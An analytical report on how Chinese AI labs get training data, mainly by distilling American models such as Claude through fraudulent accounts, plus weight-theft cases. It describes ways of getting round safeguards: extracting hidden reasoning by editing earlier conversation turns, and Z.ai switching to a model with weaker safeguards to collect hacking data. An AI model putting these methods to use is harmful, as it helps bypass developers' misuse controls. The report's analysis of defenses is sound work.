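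American vendors want more of this business. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, have attacked Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, and that its chief executive denies helping anyone copy American models. Vendors can sell the same environment to several labs, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A Chinese lab may therefore be able to buy much of what its American rivals use, unless those rivals pay for exclusive rights or the US government forbids the sale.

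### Conversations and coding sessions

Users also produce training data. When a programmer rejects a model's change and explains why, the lab learns about a failure that its contractors might not have thought of. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that American labs benefit from a loop in which demanding users around the world reveal failures, the labs fix them, and the better models attract more such users. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and labs don't publish how much they gain from user data.

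Chinese labs probably lose some of the most useful user sessions. Lambert found that most AI developers he met in China preferred to program with Claude, although Anthropic doesn't allow its use there. When a foreign company runs Moonshot's open weights on its own servers, Moonshot doesn't see those sessions either. Companies like Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, can turn their users' sessions into training tasks.

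But popularity alone doesn't put a lab ahead. Other Chinese labs fear ByteDance's Doubao chatbot for its popularity, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have released several of the best Chinese models with far smaller businesses. Everyday chat may be much less useful for training than long coding sessions. Even where user data helps, most of it goes to whichever lab already has the best product, so it can preserve a lead but doesn't explain how the lead began.

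### How much reinforcement learning Chinese labs do

DeepSeek has published some of the best figures on post-training. Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at rental prices, or 5% of the hours that went into V3. For V3.2, at the end of 2025, DeepSeek put its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. It used about 85,000 tasks, including some 25,000 drawn from real software projects and 50,000 synthetic search problems. Models generated many of the tasks and more than 1,800 of the environments, so DeepSeek needed far fewer experts than if people had written them all.

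For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in separate fields before merging them, which lets teams collect data for each field independently. One model trainer told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite strong in a narrow field. Moonshot said that for Kimi K2 it gathered over 3,000 real software tools, generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones for the model to practise with, and could run over 10,000 simulated computers at once.

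American labs may have scaled post-training much further. Elon Musk's xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI to post-training and reinforcement learning on a single base model. For Alibaba's Qwen, an outside estimate from around the time of Kimi K2 Thinking put post-training compute at only about 5% of pre-training compute. Putting a larger share of compute into post-training doesn't guarantee a better model, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

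One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier are more interested in imitating good solutions than in reinforcement learning, because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. Imitation also needs only one good solution per task, while reinforcement learning needs many attempts.

### Does the data lead come down to compute and money?

Compute seems to account for most of the cost of reinforcement learning. The start-up Mechanize estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each training task. The task itself usually costs $200 to $2,000, so compute makes up between 55% and 92% of the combined cost. A Chinese lab that received a free copy of every American environment would still have to pay for most of the training. The difference is larger across a whole company. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments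 with the $19 billion that OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

DeepSeek's V3.2 paper also says that open models suffer from too little compute in post-training, and it attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. Everyone Lambert met wanted more Nvidia chips. Moonshot built K3 so large because it saw pre-training, not post-training, as the weak point of open models.

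Money can also buy most of what American suppliers know. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo doubts that data start-ups have any lasting advantage over one another and notes that some labs, such as Anthropic, have tried many of them. Palazzolo reports elsewhere that Appen, an older Australian company, increasingly serves Chinese model builders.

Some of the problem is organizational, however, and chips won't fix it. A person familiar with ByteDance told Z Finance that its video team has some of the world's best data because highly paid researchers do the data work themselves. Language teams at large Chinese internet companies haven't copied this, according to Z Finance, because promotions go to people who publish papers and design architectures, and it is hard to get credit for cleaning data. One unnamed person told Huxiu that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek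 work on data, which would make it an exception. Liang has also said that half of the core researchers work on annotation.

American labs also have better partners nearby. Anthropic works with the biology software company Benchling, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe. These companies know their own products better than any contractor who builds a copy. Lambert notes that China's business software industry has always been tiny, so Chinese labs have fewer such companies to work with. This could hold back their models in office work even if they had as many chips as American labs.

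A shortage of chips can lead a lab to put more money and work into data. One purchasing manager told Z Finance that large Chinese companies had approved huge budgets for chips and data, and since the best chips were hard to get, they might as well buy more data. Huxiu reports that researchers sometimes label data while their experiments wait for chips. If data were the main constraint, this spending should soon improve results.

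The big increase in Chinese data buying hasn't yet shown up in results on long tasks, where Chinese models are weakest. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did far worse than GPT-6 Astra on the long research tasks that Artificial Analysis added in October. A shortage of good training environments would explain that, but so would a shortage of compute, because each attempt at a long task uses many tokens and most attempts fail. The increase in buying began only this year, and labs need months to turn new tasks into a finished model. If the gap is just as wide at the end of 2027, when Chinese labs will have had better environments for a year or more, a lack of data will be a poor explanation for it.

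## How much Chinese labs gain by training on American models' outputs

A lab that is short of expert-written tasks can get similar material from a better model. Claude or GPT can write a worked solution in minutes, usually for much less than a lawyer or programmer would charge, and without using the lab's own chips. American companies and officials say that Chinese labs have collected millions of such answers, in breach of the terms of service. They have published a good deal of evidence of this, but very little about how much it improves the resulting models.

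### How one model learns from another

In 2015 three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, described a way to train a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 70%, "therefore" 25% and "hence" 5%. The student moves toward all three figures at once. Someone who buys access to Claude or GPT can't do this, because the companies don't reveal the necessary probabilities, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The buyer sees only the words that the model chose. In each case, training tries to make one quantity as small as possible:

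with the teacher's probabilities: −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

with text alone: −ln q(chosen token)

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. Averaged over enough samples, the two methods teach the same thing, but a student trained only on text needs many examples to learn that "therefore" would also have been a good choice.

A lab gains less from training on a model's final answers than on the reasoning behind them. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. American labs therefore hide the reasoning. OpenAI has done so since o1, and Google showed Gemini's reasoning for a while before hiding it too. Distillers still try to get the models to write out their reasoning.

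A stronger model can also help without supplying text for the student model to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes using one to clean existing training data and grade the student's attempts. Grading matters most for work that no simple program can check, such as converting a codebase so that it still does everything the original did. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs do much of this grading during reinforcement learning, because the strongest models cost too much to use as graders and the grades are unreliable.

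Imitation is most useful for getting a model started on a new kind of task. Suppose a model solves such a task once in 1,000 attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to work. If training on a stronger model's worked examples raises that to once in 50, the model can then improve through reinforcement learning.

A student model usually ends up weaker than its teacher, partly because its training data mostly shows the teacher doing well and rarely shows how to recover from the student's own mistakes. A student that makes a mistake at 1% of steps will make at least one in 63% of 100-step tasks. Reinforcement learning handles this better because the model trains on its own attempts. But a lab has to generate those attempts with its own model, which Interconnects notes takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

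A distilled model does sometimes outperform the model it was trained on, though. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

### The accusations

Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining its models' hidden reasoning. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and disguised where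 their requests came from. According to Lawfare, Google reported a single campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini but didn't say who was behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first large counts that month. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted.

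On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum on industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the copied abilities might not last as American labs got better at detecting and blocking distillation. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Claude Fable 5.

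Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five. The table shows its figures alongside the earlier ones. All the figures are minimums.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not given |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not given |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not given |
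| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The other two labs were MiniMax and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition.

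Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs mostly got access through resellers that run large numbers of accounts under false identities. Some labs also bought saved conversations from third parties. The resellers also have many ordinary customers, which makes a lab's requests harder to pick out. CNAS adds that a lab can spread its requests over several cloud companies, so none of them sees the whole campaign.

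Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. If this is right, anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services, rather than by running the downloaded weights, may have been testing Claude part of the time.

Outsiders can't check the counts, but Anthropic gives specific grounds for its attributions. In February it said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to the company's public product plans. OpenAI and Google describe similar behavior on their own systems.

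### Errors in the September advisory

The NSA, CISA and the FBI went further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. They inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. In their summary, they say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost, but not by how much.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the 12 didn't exist yet, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September). The last two also came out after the period the advisory gives for the campaign, late 2024 to mid-2025. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI has never released.

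The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models, since DeepSeek kept updating both through the release of V3.2 at the end of 2025. DeepSeek could have used most of the listed models to train those versions. But the advisory explicitly refers to the R1 of early 2025, and the agencies use the distillation claim to dispute the famous cost figure for the original V3. GPT-5 came out after both models, so its outputs can't have been used to train them. The evidence about the original R1 is still what Microsoft and OpenAI reported.

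The list for Moonshot has problems too. It counts Google's image model twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI releases under a permissive license, so using its outputs doesn't require fake accounts or violate any ban on access.

The most serious claim about Moonshot is that it used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic, which makes Fable, accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Opus but doesn't back the claim about Fable. It says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. The agencies may have other evidence about Fable, but they would need to publish some of it to settle the matter.

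The agencies do not appear to have corrected the advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeated the DeepSeek list without mentioning the dates. These mistakes are a reason to give little weight to the word "core", which no published measurement supports. They don't clear the companies, because Anthropic's counts come from its own records.

### What the volume can show

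Comparing exchanges with training data requires converting them into tokens. In February Interconnects estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert said that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. His own team had used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples for Olmo 3, an American open model. At Interconnects' rate per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo set.

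So Alibaba could have collected more than enough. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February disclosure would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. Lambert nevertheless expected these exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's V4. They were few for a modern training set, and he suspected they came from a small team's experiment.

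But an exchange isn't the same as a training example, because each new request in a coding session usually includes everything said so far. If a session grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 50 turns, the model processes about 1.3 million tokens, but only 50,000 of them are new. Adding up the tokens in every exchange can therefore overstate the amount of new text by a factor of 25.

Much of the traffic also had other purposes. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean data it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and reinforcement learning environments, which may have been valuable but isn't distillation in the usual sense. One lab sent 12,000 requests just to find out which ways of extracting Claude's reasoning worked, and most of them failed.

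CNAS argues that the labs' effort to distill American models would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think the labs gain something, but it doesn't show that they gain a lot, because a model's answers are cheap compared with experts' answers and even a modest improvement would be worth the price.

The number of exchanges a lab collects does not seem to determine how capable its models are. Anthropic attributes less than a sixth as many exchanges to Moonshot as to Alibaba, and Alibaba has more chips, yet Moonshot's K3 beat Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max by almost four points on Epoch's index. The comparison is rough, since some of the traffic came too late for either model and Moonshot may have relied on other American models.

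Changes in the gap don't closely match the timing of the known campaigns either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington think tank, estimates from Epoch's chart that the American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns had been running for more than a few months, by the agencies' account. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Still, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown faster in 2025 without distillation.

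### Experiments and estimates

The best controlled comparison comes from DeepSeek's own models. The 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 50% with ByteDance's improvements. When DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate R1's answers, it scored 73%, so imitating a stronger model helped this small model much more than reinforcement learning did.

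DeepSeek did the same with smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
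| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

None of the students matched R1 on any test, and the size of the gap varied widely between tests. The smallest student scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than AIME's. It did little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of 100 or more on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA.

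Epoch AI's overall guess is that distillation gives a several-fold saving, but not a tenfold one, based partly on two broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does worse at recalling facts.

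If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a fivefold saving almost eight. If the leading Chinese models benefited from savings this large, distillation would explain much of why they aren't further behind. A fourfold saving would by itself explain how DeepSeek's V4 did so well on a twentieth of the American leaders' compute.

V4 Pro and K3 probably gained less than the models in these experiments. Most of the experiments trained a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, whereas V4 Pro and K3 are very large and their makers are good at reinforcement learning. DeepSeek is also known to have had only 150,000 exchanges with Claude before V4. The 12.1 million exchanges came in July 2026, three months after V4's release. They could have helped V4.1 Flash, which came out in September, but nobody has shown that they did. DeepSeek credits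 that model's post-training gains to better data.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation mostly provides a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. Beren has first-hand knowledge of the method because he works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. According to Beren, labs have more trouble with building varied environments that are hard to cheat and with unreliable graders, and a stronger model's answers don't solve either problem. Getting a first few successes is rarely the main obstacle, in Beren's view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples. A lab that lost access to Claude could have its own model try each problem many times and train on the successes.

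Beren admits that this takes more compute. That would be a minor inconvenience for a lab with plenty of chips, but the Chinese labs' main problem is that they don't have enough. An American model's answers are computed in American data centers, and Interconnects calls buying those answers one of the few ways to get more compute when chips are unavailable. Part of the benefit of distillation may therefore be the use of American compute.

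Lambert agrees with Beren that imitation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open reasoning models have found it hard to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. Lambert expects imitation to help most in fields that are new to a lab, such as the research-level physics tested by CritPt, where American models are far ahead. Even there, much work remains after the first round of imitation.

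Anthropic says its own experiments found "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and tool use after training on fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. It gives no scores and doesn't describe the models it trained. Publishing those results would do more to show how much the labs gain than another count of exchanges would.

Measuring the gain properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the American data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that repeating a full training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not carry over to larger models or longer tasks. CNAS still considers the evidence strong enough to act on. It cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies must break free of their "reliance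 on shortcuts". His remark suggests that distillation is common but doesn't show how much Chinese labs gain from it.

### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking tests than on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's filters block most requests for help with advanced attacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little hacking. The testers switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills that a lab could hardly have copied from filtered answers.

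Z.ai's behavior fits this explanation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking solutions from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to another American lab's top model, which they thought had weaker safeguards, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Z.ai evidently thought that it needed this data and that safeguards could stop it from collecting it.

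But Chinese models also do badly on tasks that no filter blocks, such as CAISI's private test of rewriting programs. This looks more like a general weakness on long, exacting tasks, which would also hurt their hacking. Anthropic's own research also counts against the filter explanation. The company found that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about cybersecurity, because better reasoning helps in every subject.

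In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) objected in April to the White House's claim that copies never match the original, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. The later tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 don't suggest that Chinese models had taken a general lead in hacking. One would expect scores like K3's from a heavily distilled model, but a lab that never distilled and had too little compute for long tasks could get similar ones.

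### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the June ones. Beijing has called the American accusations baseless.

DeepSeek wrote in the revised version of its R1 paper that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into the last stage of V3's pre-training, but that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since people post such answers all over the internet. Chinese models sometimes say that they are Claude or ChatGPT, which Lambert puts down to training on those models' answers. Some of those answers could have come from ordinary web pages, which makes this popular evidence of deliberate copying less convincing.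 DeepSeek's statement is only about V3, though, and doesn't address Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's activity in 2026.

Some outsiders defend distillation. Beren says that American labs do much the same thing with people, by paying experts to write down their reasoning, and that Chinese labs copy models because it's cheaper. But unlike those experts, Anthropic neither agreed to this nor got paid for it. Just Security discusses a more awkward objection, that American labs trained their own models on material from the internet without asking its owners. This objection is relevant to whether anyone should punish distillation, but not to how well it works.

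### What restrictions have shown so far

To defend against distillation, American labs look for suspicious patterns in requests, share what they find with each other and ban accounts. Anthropic now asks some users to prove their identity, and Claude gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also made it harder for new accounts to alter earlier parts of a conversation, a common way of extracting the reasoning. The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make the data less useful to them.

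None of this had cut the labs off by the summer of 2026. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June and, if the June and September figures count traffic in the same way, at least 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks. The increase may only reflect Anthropic getting better at recognizing Alibaba's traffic, but there is no sign that the bans reduced that traffic.

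Hiding models' reasoning hasn't clearly slowed Chinese labs either. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the first day, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that open models have caught up with the first closed model of each generation in half the time the previous generation took. Z.ai's failure with Fable is the defenders' clearest success, and it concerned a single skill.

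Withholding a model altogether is a stronger measure. Anthropic says it hasn't seen anyone try to distill the restricted Mythos Preview. Three months after that model's release in April, K3 was still far behind it at writing exploits, but Chinese labs often take longer than that to match public models too. This comparison is also useful only for skills in which Mythos Preview is well ahead of every public model. GPT-5.5 was almost as good at rewriting programs, for example, so Chinese labs could learn that skill from GPT-5.5 instead.

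The lag has grown since October, but the timing makes it doubtful that the tighter defenses are the cause. A lab needs months to turn new data into a finished model, so a loss of access in late summer should show up mainly in models released from about December onward. American labs also released several strong models that autumn, which could have widened the lag. From now on, any effect of the defenses will be hard to separate from that of the November rule on rented chips, which could slow the same labs at the same time.

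Even losing all access to American models' outputs might not set Chinese labs back for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the setback to be temporary and worst for independent labs, because large companies like ByteDance have valuable data of their own and others could buy data from a growing Chinese industry. Chinese labs can also distill each other's open models, so what one has already learned from Claude remains available to the rest. They would lose access to what American models learn next, which matters most in fields where no Chinese model is good enough to train the others.

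## The evidence that states have tried to steal model weights

Anyone who stole the weights of Claude or GPT would have the model itself and wouldn't need to collect its answers through false accounts. As of early December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. Thieves have taken documents, messages and a supplier's files from the American AI industry, but nobody has proved that a government was behind any of them. The clearest known attempt by a group with suspected Chinese links was a failed phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff in 2024.

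| Case | Taken or sought | By whom | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Chip and data center documents | An employee, Linwei Ding | A judge overturned the jury's finding |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Someone with access to a research release | None known |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Internal messages | An unnamed hacker | OpenAI believed there was none |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Access to employees' computers | A hacking group | Suspected of being based in China |
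| Mercor, 2026 | A data supplier's files | Suspected criminals | None known |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Conversations in a meeting room | An employee, according to prosecutors | None named |

Weights have leaked before, through people who had permission to have them. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an early version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Neither was quite a frontier model. The companies learned of the leaks because the leakers published the files, which a spy agency would have no reason to do.

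### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centers. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says more than 2,000 pages, probably counting only the pages that contained trade secrets.

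The files described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics chips. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's description doesn't mention model weights. A company with these files could have saved engineering work on chips and data centers, but would still have had to make the chips and train a model.

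While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late in 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, saying he would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

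Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. To prove this, the Justice Department relied on the talent program and on evidence that Ding planned to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026)).

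The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August, mainly because of the timing. By the prosecutors' account, Ding had finished taking the files by April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese government bodies dated from September 2023 or later. The prosecutors replied that he had planned to do so since 2022, and that he had downloaded the files again in December 2023. Chhabria found the first claim too speculative and said the prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

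Chhabria wrote in the ruling that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft doesn't sound like an operation run by an intelligence service. Chhabria described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

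The theft convictions stood. Each carries up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

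The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says of the ruling that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". Accounts of Chinese espionage that cite the January verdict without mentioning the August ruling therefore overstate the evidence.

The US government still treats the case as a matter of national security. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities on 19 October. The four are connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The sanctions don't restore the finding that Chhabria overturned, because the law behind them covers significant thefts of trade secrets whether or not a foreign government was involved.

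### Three incidents at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times, which revealed the incident in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

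Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check that belief. Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security. The messages may have been useful to a rival, since engineers discuss unpublished methods and failed experiments in such messages.

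The 2024 case has a stronger link to China. In May the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization, and suggested that the attackers wanted non-public information about generative AI. In October OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group, which it called SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and emailed malicious software to its employees. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work accounts.

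This is the best public evidence that hackers connected to China have targeted a frontier lab. "China-based" describes where the group works, not who pays it, though such groups often work for the state. Because the emails failed, nobody knows what the senders would have looked for. They may have wanted weights, research plans or information about OpenAI's customers.

In the latest case, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint says that cameras recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to use, about six times in September, and later recorded him checking behind the television. It also says that he left a bag containing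 another recorder elsewhere in the building.

The charge is illegal interception of conversations, which doesn't require a link to a foreign government. The complaint names no sponsor and doesn't explain why the defendant wanted the recordings. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. He could have been working for a government, a competitor, an investor or himself, and his nationality isn't evidence for any of these.

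### Suppliers, chip companies and rival labs

Attackers can also learn about a lab through its suppliers. In spring 2026 the data vendor Mercor confirmed that attackers had reached it through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have its files, and Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Wired. A data supplier's files can show which skills a lab is trying to improve and how it grades its models, but they don't contain the lab's weights. In this case, the evidence suggested the attackers were criminals seeking money.

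Some of the cases don't involve China. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before starting a new job at OpenAI. In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three engineers with taking documents about processor security from Google and other companies and sending some to Iran. Neither case is much evidence about Chinese models, since one is about competition between American labs and the other about chips.

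A South Korean case may matter more to China's AI industry. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, with passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer with state investors. Memory is one of the main limits on Huawei's production of AI chips. If the charges are true, the theft involved no AI model but could eventually give Chinese labs more compute.

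The Justice Department is investigating whether Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, broke the law that requires foreign agents to register. American intelligence reportedly tracked extensive contacts between her and China's main spy agency during her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says he knew nothing of the contacts. *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia* (Tangermann, 2026) reports this, though the investigation it describes is into her and not the company. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised company secrets or national security (CBS News, *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*). The accusations concern chips and access to them.

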